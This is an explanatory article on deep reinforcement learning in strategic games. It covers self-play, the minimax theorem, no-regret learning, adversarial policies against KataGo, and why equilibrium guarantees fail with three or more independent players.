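# Deep reinforcement learning in strategic games with more than two players, and how many games it needs to learn

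## What does a deep reinforcement learning system do when it learns a game?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network stores what the agent has learned. The network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a chess position into an output such as a choice of move.

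Strategic games have been the method's best-known testing ground. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one in Seoul. Specialists had expected such a result to be at least ten years away. In the textbook *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020) says games are practical to work on because the rules determine who has won, so nobody can dispute whether a program has improved.

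Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network because no computer can store the best move for every position in a large game. Plaat gives estimates of roughly 10^47 possible positions for chess and 10^170 for Go. A network has far fewer weights than the game has positions, so it has to treat similar positions alike. For the same reason, it returns an answer, good or bad, even for a position that never came up in training.

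### The training loop

The network mainly learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each legal move in each situation. Most systems also train a value network, which estimates the result a player can expect from a position. In two-player board games, the estimate usually ranges from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). The policy and value networks can share weights. In AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, shogi and Go, a single network produces both the move probabilities and the value estimate (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

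Training starts from random weights, so the agent plays badly at first. It plays each game to the end, drawing its moves at random according to the policy's probabilities. If it always chose the most probable move, it would never find out whether another was better. Programmers often add extra noise so that the agent occasionally tries unlikely moves.

A deep reinforcement learning system can learn a game through self-play, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) define in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. Only computing power limits the number of games the agent can play this way, and its opponent remains about as strong as it is throughout training.

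When the game ends, the rules turn the final position into a reward. AlphaZero's rewards are −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. In poker, the natural reward is the number of chips won or lost. In a four-player game, the reward might depend on whether the player finishes first, second, third or last.

The training program then goes back over the recorded moves and alters the weights slightly, so that moves that led to good results become more likely and moves that led to bad results become less likely. In one common family of methods, policy gradients with a value network, the change for each move depends on the difference *z* − *v*, where *z* is the reward at the end and *v* is the value network's estimate at the time of the move. Suppose the network rated a position at −0.5 and the player went on to win, for a reward of 1. The difference is 1.5, and the move played there becomes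 a good deal more likely. If the network had rated the position at 0.9, the difference would be only 0.1 and the move's probability would change much less, because a win from a winning position is weak evidence about any one move. The program also shifts *v* towards *z*, and the next batch of games begins with the new weights.

The result of a long game is a crude measure of its individual moves. A player can win despite three blunders, and the update will then reinforce the blunders along with the other moves. The error averages out only over many games, because blunders lead to losses more often than to wins. Plaat notes more generally that the more steps separate an action from its reward, the less reliable the signal becomes and the more samples the learner needs. The value network helps by evaluating positions during the game, but it has to learn to do this from the same results.

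Some systems add lookahead search, which means examining possible continuations before choosing a move. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move of its training games. Each simulation started from the current position and followed a line of play, favouring moves that the policy rated as likely, that the value estimates rated as good and that earlier simulations had seldom tried. The search then produced move probabilities of its own, in proportion to how often the simulations had chosen each move. These tend to be better than the network's first guess, because they come from looking ahead, and so they can serve as the lesson. For each position the training program reduces the quantity

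$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here **p** stands for the network's move probabilities, **π** for the search's probabilities, θ for the weights and *c* for a small constant. The first term shrinks as the value estimate approaches the actual result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. The third keeps the weights from growing large, which helps prevent the network from memorising chance details of particular games. If the network gives a move a probability of 10% and the search settles on 60%, the update raises the network's probability. The next search then starts from a better guess and can look further ahead.

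In this version the result of the game affects the policy only indirectly. It corrects the value estimate, which guides later searches, and the policy learns from those searches. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and the program can play straight from the policy or keep searching at each move. Plaat points out that the search that picks moves in a real match does the same calculation as the search that produces better examples during training.

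### What counts as playing well

An agent that beats its earlier versions has improved but may still not play well. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on several parties, has more exact standards for good play, which vary with the kind of game.

A player here is a party with its own result, so a game can have fewer players than people. Bridge has four people in two partnerships, and a match of the video game Dota has two teams of five. Plaat lists both as multiplayer games, but for a learning system they are two-sided, because teammates win or lose together. In the stricter sense, a multiplayer game has three or more players who each pursue their own result, as in six-handed poker.

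In a zero-sum game, the players' gains and losses always add up to zero. In a general-sum game they need not, so players can gain or lose together. Two-player board games such as chess and Go are zero-sum, but zero-sum games can have any number of players. Six-player poker is zero-sum because every chip one player wins is a chip another has lost, unless a casino takes a cut of each pot. Plaat classifies poker as non-zero-sum, although it fits the formal definition that Zhang and colleagues give.

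Games also differ in what the players can see. In a game of perfect information, such as Go, players move one at a time, and each knows the whole state of the game and everything that has happened in it. All other games have imperfect, or hidden, information, for example because players hold private cards or because they move simultaneously, each choosing without seeing the others' choices.

Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum if the winner of a round gets +1, the loser gets −1, and both players get 0 for a draw. It also has hidden information, because each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. If one player had to show a hand first, the other would win every round. If each player instead lost a point for a draw, the game would be general-sum, because both players would want to avoid draws but still disagree about who should win.

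Under the ordinary rules, if an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, paper earns an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round. Rock earns 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and scissors earns 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. The best response, the policy that earns the most against a fixed set of opponents, is to play paper every time. But a player who always plays paper loses every round to anyone who notices and switches to scissors.

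A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing alone. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which both players choose each hand with probability one third. Every policy earns zero on average against a player who does this, so neither player can gain by changing alone, and a player who uses this policy cannot lose on average.

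The equilibrium policy is safe, but it averages zero points a round even against the opponent who plays rock too often, while always playing paper averages a quarter of a point. So "the best way to play" can mean the policy that nobody can beat or the policy that wins most from these particular opponents, and a system trained towards one may do poorly when judged by the other.

### Samples, and what they do not measure

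The agent learns from samples. The smallest unit is a single step, which consists of a position, a move and what followed. Researchers also count whole games or, for video games, frames and years of simulated play. These units are hard to convert because games differ in length. A hand of poker may take a few decisions and a game of Go a couple of hundred. Counts can also vary within one benchmark. In the usual set-up for Atari video games, the program repeats each chosen action for four frames, so a training run contains four times as many frames as decisions. *Acme* (2020), a paper on a software framework for reinforcement learning, counts decisions, while much of the Atari literature counts frames.

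Lookahead search makes it even harder to compare systems by the number of games they trained on. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training, and a count of training games leaves these out. Two systems that each learned from a million games may therefore have examined very different numbers of positions.

Sample efficiency is how much skill an agent gains from a given amount of experience. Researchers usually measure it, as in *Small batch deep reinforcement learning* (2023), by counting the interactions with the environment that an agent needs to reach a fixed level of performance. The level is fixed because a program that trained on ten times as many games as its rival and plays far better may be no less efficient, having only trained for longer. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, warns of the opposite mistake, which is to take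 a better score as a sign of greater efficiency. Where a simulator produces samples easily, the better score may come from using more of them, even if the algorithm learns no more from each.

Sample efficiency is also separate from training time, computation and money. In Silver and colleagues' training runs, AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours and 21 million games of Go in 34 hours. Go took longer despite the smaller number of games, largely because it has a bigger board and longer games. Each move took about 200 milliseconds of search, compared with 40 in chess. The nine hours of chess training were still expensive, because the team used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the networks. One of those 5,000 processors would have needed about five years to generate the chess games on its own.

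Learning from fewer samples can make training take longer. A program can learn more from each game by updating its weights many times on the same data, but every update takes computation. When the simulator is fast, *Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demonstration Efficiency* (2024), a paper on robot learning, recommends collecting more samples and making fewer updates for each, so that training finishes sooner. Families of algorithms also differ in this trade-off. According to *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), methods that use a model of the environment tend to need the fewest interactions, but their updates take a lot of computation, whereas evolutionary methods need enormous numbers of interactions but are easy to spread over many machines.

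Wasting samples may be sensible in a card game that a computer can deal thousands of times a second, but it is a bad idea for a robot that wears out or for any game that must be learned by playing against people.

### Two facts to explain

Most of the games in which deep reinforcement learning has had famous successes have two sides. Zhang and colleagues list Go, chess, poker and video games as the high-profile cases for self-play. Go and chess have two players, and the video games on the list are StarCraft, played one against one, and Dota, played by two teams. DeepStack, one of the poker programs they cite, faced a single opponent at a time. On the theoretical side, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the methods for two-player zero-sum games as complete and ready to use, whereas no procedure always converges to a Nash equilibrium in general-sum games.

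These successes also took far more games than a person plays in a lifetime. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) estimates that Lee Sedol had played around 50,000 games of Go. AlphaGo had learned from at least 100 million by the time it played him, about two thousand times as many.

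## Why does self-play work so well with two opposed sides?

In a two-player zero-sum game, one number describes the result for both sides, because whatever one player wins the other loses. Let *J*(π₁, π₂) be player 1's average result when the players use policies π₁ and π₂. Player 1 tries to maximize *J* and player 2 tries to minimize it.

Suppose player 1 had to announce a policy before the game, and player 2 could then pick the best reply to it. The announcement does not give away the moves. Someone who announces "each hand a third of the time" in rock-paper-scissors still hides the next hand. Even so, having to announce first looks like a disadvantage. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that it costs nothing, as long as the players may choose their moves at random. His result is the minimax theorem:

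$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2} J(\pi_1,\pi_2) \;=\; \min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1} J(\pi_1,\pi_2) \;=\; v$$

The left expression is the best result player 1 can secure by announcing first. The middle expression is player 1's result if player 2 announces first and both play as well as possible. Both equal *v*, the value of the game. If the players can't choose at random, the two expressions can differ. For example, a player who must announce a single hand in rock-paper-scissors always loses, so the left side would be −1 and the middle +1.

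A game's value need not be zero. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, calculated it for several small games. In 3×3 Dark Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board without seeing the other's pieces. The game is worth 1.0 to the player who moves first, which means a certain win. If a player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn, the value drops to 0.38.

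A two-player zero-sum game may have several equilibria, but it does not matter which one each player has learned. Suppose that policies *a* and *b* form one equilibrium and *c* and *d* another, with player 1 using *a* or *c*. Policy *a* guarantees player 1 an expected payoff of at least *v*, the value of the game, against any opponent, and policy *d* holds player 1 to at most *v*. When *a* plays *d*, player 1's expected payoff is therefore exactly *v*, and neither player can do better by changing policy alone. Two programs that have each learned an equilibrium policy are thus in equilibrium when they play each other, even if they were trained separately.

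An equilibrium policy also guarantees at least the value of the game on average against every opponent, even one that has studied the policy for years. If the players alternate who moves first, any first-move advantage cancels out, and the policy cannot lose on average. This is the main reason self-play can prepare a program for opponents it has never played. The program needs only a policy close to equilibrium, not a model of how people play, and it can look for that policy by playing against itself.

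Exploitability measures how close it has come. Rudolph and colleagues define it as

$$\text{expl}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1, \pi_2')}{2}$$

A policy's exploitability is the average result of the best possible opponent, who knows the policy and plays each side half the time. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, while playing each hand a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

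### Why average play approaches equilibrium

No-regret learning is one way to reach an equilibrium. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned per round with the best fixed policy, chosen in hindsight. A no-regret learner adjusts its play so that its regret shrinks towards zero, whatever the opponent does.

Suppose two such learners have played many rounds, each has a regret of at most ε, and player 1's average result is *u*. No fixed policy could have earned player 1 more than *u* + ε against the policies that player 2 used. Facing those policies one after another gives the same average as facing a mixture that picks one of them at random each time, so no policy earns more than *u* + ε against player 2's average play.

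Player 2's average result is −*u*, since the game is zero-sum. The same argument shows that nobody can hold player 1's average play below *u* − ε. Putting both limits into the formula for exploitability gives

$$\text{expl}(\bar\pi) \le \frac{(u+\varepsilon)-(u-\varepsilon)}{2} = \varepsilon$$

The bar denotes average play. The unknown *u* cancels because one player's gain is the other's loss. As regret goes to zero, so does exploitability, and the average policies approach a Nash equilibrium. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind many poker programs, applies this idea separately at each decision point in a game.

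The proof covers only the average of past policies. Rudolph and colleagues explain that in a game with many moves, playing this average means picking one past policy at random before the game and following it to the end. A neural network in ordinary training keeps only its latest policy, which may be far from equilibrium.

### Going in circles

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes the environment follows fixed rules. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that a learner may treat the other players as part of the environment only while their policies stay fixed. But in self-play, the opponent's policy changes with every update.

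Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of this problem. Suppose a program starts by always playing rock, and each new version learns the best response to the last. The second version always plays paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Each new version wins every round against the one before it, so a chart of those wins would show constant success. But the fourth version is identical to the first, and all of them have an exploitability of 1.

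Smaller steps do not solve the problem. For example, a policy might play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. Against a copy of itself, rock earns 0 on average, paper 0.25 and scissors −0.25. One standard update multiplies each probability by *e* raised to that hand's average payoff, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The new policy is about 49% rock, 32% paper and 19% scissors, which is slightly further from equal thirds than before. With more updates, paper overtakes rock, which makes scissors profitable, and the policy moves around the equilibrium in a slowly widening loop. It never settles at equal thirds, but if the steps are small, its average over one lap is close to them.

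In naive self-play, the simplest form of this training, the agent plays only against its latest self. According to Rudolph and colleagues, policy-gradient methods used this way generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically in games with hidden information.

### Averaging, pools of opponents and regularisation

The oldest remedy for this cycling is fictitious play, in which each new policy is a best response to the average of all earlier ones. If the learner again starts with rock, paper is the best response, first to rock and then to an equal mix of rock and paper, so the learner plays it twice. The average is now one third rock and two thirds paper, against which paper and scissors do equally well. If the learner breaks the tie by choosing scissors, scissors stays a best response for three rounds. After six rounds the average is one sixth rock, one third paper and one half scissors, and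 its exploitability has fallen from 1 to 1/6. The individual policies keep cycling, but their average approaches equal thirds.

Finding a best response takes little computation in rock-paper-scissors, but in a large game each one takes a complete reinforcement learning run, and fictitious play may need very many such runs.

The double oracle method keeps a pool of past policies instead of a plain average. At each stage it computes how well every policy in the pool does against every other, finds the equilibrium of the small game of choosing among them, and trains a new policy against the resulting mixture. Weak early policies can drop out of the mixture. Like fictitious play, double oracle converges in theory but can be slow.

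Large systems have often used rougher versions of a pool. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, played about 80% of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older ones, to keep it from forgetting how to beat them. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, trained in a league that included "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the main agents. The main agents then had to learn to defend those weaknesses.

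Regularisation makes the latest policy itself settle down, by adding a penalty that pulls it towards a reference policy. Magnetic mirror descent, a method from 2023, chooses each new policy as

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi}\, q(A) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)$$

Here *q*(*A*) is the expected result of move *A*, and KL is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The first term favours moves with higher expected results. The second pulls the policy towards a reference ρ, the "magnet", with strength α. The third keeps it close to the current policy π_t, and a larger η allows a larger step.

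In the rock-paper-scissors example, suppose the magnet gives each move a probability of one third, with η = 1 and α = 0.5. The update now changes the policy from 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors to about 44%, 33% and 23%. This is closer to equilibrium, whereas the update without the magnet moved the policy away from it.

In most games, though, equal probabilities are not an equilibrium, so a constant pull towards them keeps the policy from reaching one. Regularised Nash dynamics deals with this by changing the reference policy. The learner trains until its policy settles under the penalty, makes that policy the new reference, and starts again. Each round ends closer to an equilibrium of the original game. DeepMind used the method in DeepNash, its program for the board game Stratego. *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (2026) proposes a way to make the latest policy converge in zero-sum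 games without the penalty.

### Does hidden information need special algorithms?

For about a decade, most researchers assumed that hidden-information games needed algorithms based on fictitious play, double oracle or regret minimisation. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that ordinary policy-gradient methods could do as well if tuned properly. These methods, of which proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the most widely used, limit the size of each update and usually include an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the policy random. Magnetic mirror descent with a uniform magnet does much the same.

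To test the idea, the team wrote programs that calculate exact exploitability in five two-player games: Liar's Dice and two versions each of Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, in which the players cannot see each other's marks. Depending on the game, a player can face between 6 million and 27 million distinguishable situations. The team compared seven algorithms. Three were ordinary policy-gradient methods, including PPO and magnetic mirror descent. The other four represented fictitious play, double oracle, regret minimisation and regularised Nash dynamics.

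For each pairing of game and algorithm, the team tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, for a total of 5,250 tuning runs. It then reran the five best settings for each pairing with ten new seeds, which added 1,750 runs. Each of the 7,000 runs lasted 10 million steps, and together they took more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

None of the four specialised algorithms outperformed the ordinary methods. The regret-based one was uncompetitive in all five games, and the double-oracle one in most of them. Fictitious play and regularised Nash dynamics matched or nearly matched the ordinary methods in a few cases. There were also gaps when the algorithms played each other directly. In 3×3 Dark Hex, magnetic mirror descent averaged 0.52 points a game against the regret-based algorithm and 0.23 against fictitious play. A win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and draws are impossible, so it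 won about 76% and 62% of those games.

The experiment does not vindicate naive self-play, because the policy-gradient methods were already regularised. Their tuning started from a stronger entropy bonus than researchers normally use, taken from earlier work on magnetic mirror descent. This may have helped them, since the tuning only searched around each algorithm's starting values. Rudolph and colleagues also caution that four of the five games are alike and that a longer run might have changed the ranking. They tested only one algorithm each based on fictitious play, double oracle and regret minimisation, out of dozens of published variants. Still, the experiment undermines the habit of dismissing PPO as unsuitable based on badly tuned comparisons.

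### Many characters, two sides

Dota 2, StarCraft II and Quake III Capture the Flag each have two opposed interests, as chess does, although they look very different from it. Dota 2 has ten heroes on the map, but teammates win or lose together. The same is true in the version of Capture the Flag that DeepMind studied, where several players on each side try to steal the other team's flag in a maze. A StarCraft II player may command more than a hundred units, but in AlphaStar's matches one player faced another, and all of a player's units served the same result.

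OpenAI designed the rewards in OpenAI Five so that any gain for one team was a loss for the other. Each hero had its own copy of the same network, and its reward blended its personal score with its team's average. The training program then subtracted the opposing team's average, so the rewards of all ten heroes added up to zero. A hero therefore could not profit from a deal with an enemy.

A team can't always be treated as a single player, because the minimax theorem assumes that each side can randomise as a unit, and teammates who cannot communicate may be unable to do that. Suppose two teammates and one opponent each choose heads or tails, and the team wins if its members match each other and differ from the opponent. If the teammates can share a secret coin toss beforehand, they win half the time. If they must each toss a separate coin, they win only a quarter of the time, because both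 coins must land on the side the opponent didn't choose.

If the opponent instead had to announce its policy first, the team could still win at least half the time. The order of announcement matters, so the equality in the theorem fails. The same problem arises in large team games wherever teammates act on separate information, but these games still have only two opposing interests.

### AlphaZero's loop

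AlphaZero applies self-play to games of perfect information. Its search grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position. In each simulation it walks down the tree, at each position choosing the move *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average estimate from earlier simulations that tried move *a* in position *s*, and *P*(*s*, *a*) is the network's probability for the move. *N*(*s*) counts visits to the position, *N*(*s*, *a*) counts how often the search has tried the move, and *c* sets how strongly the search explores. The second term is large if the network gives the move a high probability but the search has rarely tried it, and it shrinks as the search tries the move more often.

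When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network estimates its value. The search passes the estimate back up the path and changes its sign at every level, because a position worth 0.6 to the player about to move is worth −0.6 to the opponent. One estimate therefore gives the position's value for both players, and a single network can play both sides.

The program trains the network on the finished games and plays the next ones with the improved network. In AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, a new network took over self-play only after winning 55% of test games against the old one. AlphaZero dropped the test and updated one network continually.

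Perfect information simplifies this loop in two ways. Every position has a best move that a player can choose every time, so the policy does not have to learn exact probabilities for choosing among moves. The value of a position also depends only on what is on the board, so the search can analyse it without accounting for what else the players might have done.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how hidden information breaks this kind of search. If the search treats the game as turn-based, the opponent can always answer rock with paper, so rock scores as a loss. Paper and scissors score the same, so the search gives no reason to prefer any hand. If the search instead assumes that the opponent plays each hand a third of the time, every hand scores zero, and always playing rock looks as good as any other strategy. These scores don't reflect that an opponent can exploit predictable play. Poker has the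 same difficulty on a larger scale. A big bet with a strong hand earns more if the player also bluffs sometimes, so no search can value the bet from that hand alone.

### How well the guarantee holds in Go

Go is a two-player zero-sum game of perfect information, so it should suit self-play as well as any game does. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, trains much like AlphaZero and plays far better than any human. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that beat it in more than 97% of games, even when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

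The team froze KataGo and trained a new network only to beat it, letting the new program use KataGo's own network to predict its replies. The new program lets KataGo form a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late. Most amateurs can beat the new program with ordinary moves. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the new program's win rate fell only to 72%.

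Human players can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo, according to PC Gamer (*A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board*).

A 97% win rate against KataGo means that its exploitability is at least about 0.94, where the maximum is 1. This is consistent with the minimax theorem, whose guarantee applies only to a policy at equilibrium. Self-play trains the network on positions that its own copies reach, and those copies seldom build rings and surround them. The network has to generalise to other positions, and the theory does not guarantee that it will do so correctly.

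*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to repair the weakness. The first, already adopted by KataGo's developers, was to start some training games from ring positions. The improved network defeated the original attacker, but a retrained attacker that builds a larger ring beat a May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo used 65,536 simulations per move. In the second, a defender and an attacker took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the final defender's computation, still won 81% of games when the defender used 512 simulations per move. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which looks for local patterns on the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. This did not remove the weakness either.

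Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, because an agent that meets only an equally strong copy of itself may stop exploring. They infer this from having ruled out the type of network, and they did not test a different kind of training. In their nine rounds, each defender learned to stop the latest attack but not the general lesson about rings, which suggests that adding an exploiter may not be enough.

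In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* described Shin as the first human to defeat the program, although the magazine had earlier reported on Pelrine. Shin placed the two stones before KataGo's first move, which put him 18.5 points ahead with a 99% chance of winning, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. KataGo had 20 seconds per move, and 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), another Chinese report, adds that it had to stop computing during Shin's turns. An equilibrium policy guarantees only the value of the game, and for KataGo that was almost certainly a loss, so even a perfect program would have needed Shin to make mistakes.

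According to Nate Morse, a Go teacher Lantz interviewed in *go lives*, the ring trick played no part in Shin's wins. Morse thinks the best-known attacks no longer work because the developers train KataGo on each position it gets wrong. That fits Tseng and colleagues' results for old attackers against a repaired network, but they also found that newly trained attackers could beat it. Morse expects many other weaknesses remain, most of them harder for people to understand than the ring.

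## What goes wrong when a third independent player joins?

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used a majority-vote game to show how differently zero-sum games behave with three players. Each player secretly writes down a 0 or a 1, and then all three reveal their choices. If all three agree, nobody wins or loses. Otherwise the odd one out loses 2 points and the other two gain 1 each. The game has fewer moves than rock-paper-scissors, but it lacks most of the properties that make self-play dependable with two players.

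"Everyone plays 0" and "everyone plays 1" are both Nash equilibria, because a player who switched alone would lose 2 points. In a third equilibrium, each player tosses a fair coin. A player is then the odd one out a quarter of the time and in a majority of two half the time, for an average of ¼ × (−2) + ½ × 1 = 0, whichever number the player picks.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players can learn different equilibria without harm. In the majority-vote game, a player who has learned "always 0" loses 2 points every round against two players who have learned "always 1". Each of the three uses a policy from some equilibrium, but the three policies together are not an equilibrium. Equilibrium selection is the problem of working out which equilibrium to play when the others may be playing a different one.

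Playing at random does not solve it. Suppose a player picks 1 with probability *p*. This player loses an average of 2(1 − *p*) a round against two opponents who always play 1, and 2*p* against two who always play 0. If *p* = 1/2, both losses are 1, and any other value makes one of them larger. So a player can guarantee no better than an average loss of 1 point a round, even though the game is symmetric and the average player earns 0. If the opponents had to announce their choice first, the player could copy it and lose nothing. The minimax theorem fails here, as it did for the teammates with separate coins.

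### A table where every move loses

Reversing the scoring, so that the odd one out takes 1 point from each of the other players, gives a minority game. If Ann always plays 0 and Bob always plays 1, the third player, Carl, loses 1 point every round, even if he knows exactly what they will do. Playing 0 makes Bob the odd one out, and playing 1 makes Ann the odd one out.

Ann and Bob can bring this about without any agreement, and neither has a reason to change. If Carl tosses a coin, Ann wins 2 points half the time and loses 1 point the other half, an average gain of 0.5. If she switched to 1, she would lose 0.5 on average. The same holds for Bob. Carl can only affect which of the other two wins, so the three policies form a Nash equilibrium.

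All three players tossing coins instead is also an equilibrium, and everyone then earns 0. Carl therefore earns 0 in one equilibrium and −1 in another. The game has no single value for him, and we learn little about what he will earn from a promise to "play an equilibrium".

### What no-regret learning reaches instead

The proof that average play approaches equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games replaces the sequence of opponents with a random mixture of them. With two opponents, the learner has faced a sequence of pairs, so a mixture gives the same average payoff only if it picks one past round and uses both opponents' policies from that round. If each opponent draws separately from its own past policies, they will produce combinations that never came up in training.

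No-regret learners reach a kind of equilibrium in every game, but it is weaker than a Nash equilibrium. Consider two drivers who arrive at a crossing. If both go, they crash and lose 10 points each. A driver who goes while the other waits gains 1, and a driver who waits gets 0. A traffic light shows green to one driver, chosen at random, and red to the other. Neither driver gains by disobeying, and each earns 0.5 on average. This is a correlated equilibrium, a joint plan in which each player receives a private recommendation and has no reason to do anything else after seeing it.

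A coarse correlated equilibrium only requires that each player prefer following the plan to abandoning it in advance for one fixed policy. A player might still gain by ignoring a particular recommendation after seeing it. Regret is defined by the same comparison, so players have no regret if and only if the record of their joint play is a coarse correlated equilibrium (*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms*, 2026). To reach a correlated equilibrium, they must also eliminate "swap regret", which a player has if, for example, they would have done better by playing paper every time they played rock.

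In self-play nobody sends recommendations. According to MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, the learners' shared history can coordinate them as the traffic light does, because they all react to the same past rounds. New opponents do not share that history. Suppose the light breaks and each driver still goes half the time, independently of the other. They crash a quarter of the time, and each loses 2.25 points on average. Either driver would do better by always waiting. Policies taken from a correlated equilibrium therefore need not form any equilibrium when players follow them independently, so a single player cannot rely on the joint plan to choose its actions against new opponents.

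The two-player crossing becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a banker who has no moves, pays out whatever the drivers gain and collects whatever they lose.

Coarse correlated equilibria can also include strictly dominated choices. Take the version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose a point in a draw, and let each player also choose to give up 0.1 points for no benefit. This choice is strictly dominated, because the same hand always earns more without it. Suppose a signal picks at random among the six pairs of hands that avoid a draw, and both players always give up the 0.1 points. Each wins half the rounds and loses half, for an average of −0.1. A player who instead committed to one fixed hand before seeing the signal, and kept the 0.1 points, would win a third of the rounds and lose a point in the rest, for an average of −1/3. Neither player gains by committing in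 advance, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, showed that such equilibria exist. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) constructs no-regret learners that converge quickly while every player makes a strictly dominated choice in every round. The construction depends on learners chosen for the purpose. MacQueen and Wright note that the probability of counterfactual regret minimisation making a dominated move shrinks to zero. A poker program that uses this algorithm is therefore unlikely to keep paying useless fees, but having no regret would not be enough to ensure this.

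### Why a Nash equilibrium is hard to find

John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium, but his proof gives no quick way to compute one.

Computer scientists describe the difficulty with a class of problems called PPAD. Solving one is like walking through a building where every room has at most one door in and one door out. You start in a room with only a door out, and you can never return to a room you have visited, because that would require an extra door into it. The building is finite, so your walk must end in a room with no way out. But the number of rooms can double with every line added to the building's description, so the walk may take impractically long.

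PPAD consists of the problems that can be translated into a search for such a room. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard for games with three or more players and for two-player general-sum games, so a fast method for it would lead to fast methods for every problem in PPAD. Nobody knows of such a method, and most researchers believe none exists. Fast methods do exist for finding Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games, and for finding correlated and coarse correlated equilibria in games with any number of players.

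Learning cannot avoid the problem, because a learning procedure is itself a computation. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* also lists results showing that, regardless of computing time, no "uncoupled" learning rule, in which each player adjusts without knowing the others' payoffs, can converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game. In *NePPO*, Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026) name the main exceptions for which there are guarantees: two-player zero-sum games, fully cooperative games, and potential games, in which a single function tracks what each player gains or loses by changing policy.

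### Aiming for an equal share

If neither an equilibrium nor a safe policy will do as a goal, the player needs another one. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes the equal share, an average payoff of at least *C*/*n* in a symmetric game with *n* players and a total payoff of *C*. That means at least 0 in a zero-sum game, or at least one win in four at a four-player table.

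Carl's position shows that a player sometimes cannot achieve even this modest goal. Ge and colleagues prove that a player needs two conditions to be sure of an equal share in every symmetric zero-sum game. First, the opponents must all use the same policy, unlike Ann and Bob. Second, they must not change it too quickly, and the player must learn what it is. In the majority-vote game, two identical opponents who could always choose the number the player was less likely to pick would win at least 1 point a round from any policy.

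Suppose both conditions hold and every opponent uses policy *y*. A player who also used *y* would be one of *n* identical players and would earn an equal share, so the best response to *y* earns at least that much.

Few real opponents play identically, but seating them at random has nearly the same effect. Suppose half of a large pool of minority-game players always play 0 and the other half always play 1. Carl, who always plays 0, meets two 1-players a quarter of the time and wins 2 points. Half the time he meets one of each and loses 1 point. The rest of the time everyone plays 0 and he scores nothing, so his average is 0. Players who would beat him every round at a fixed table don't lower his average when a website seats them at random.

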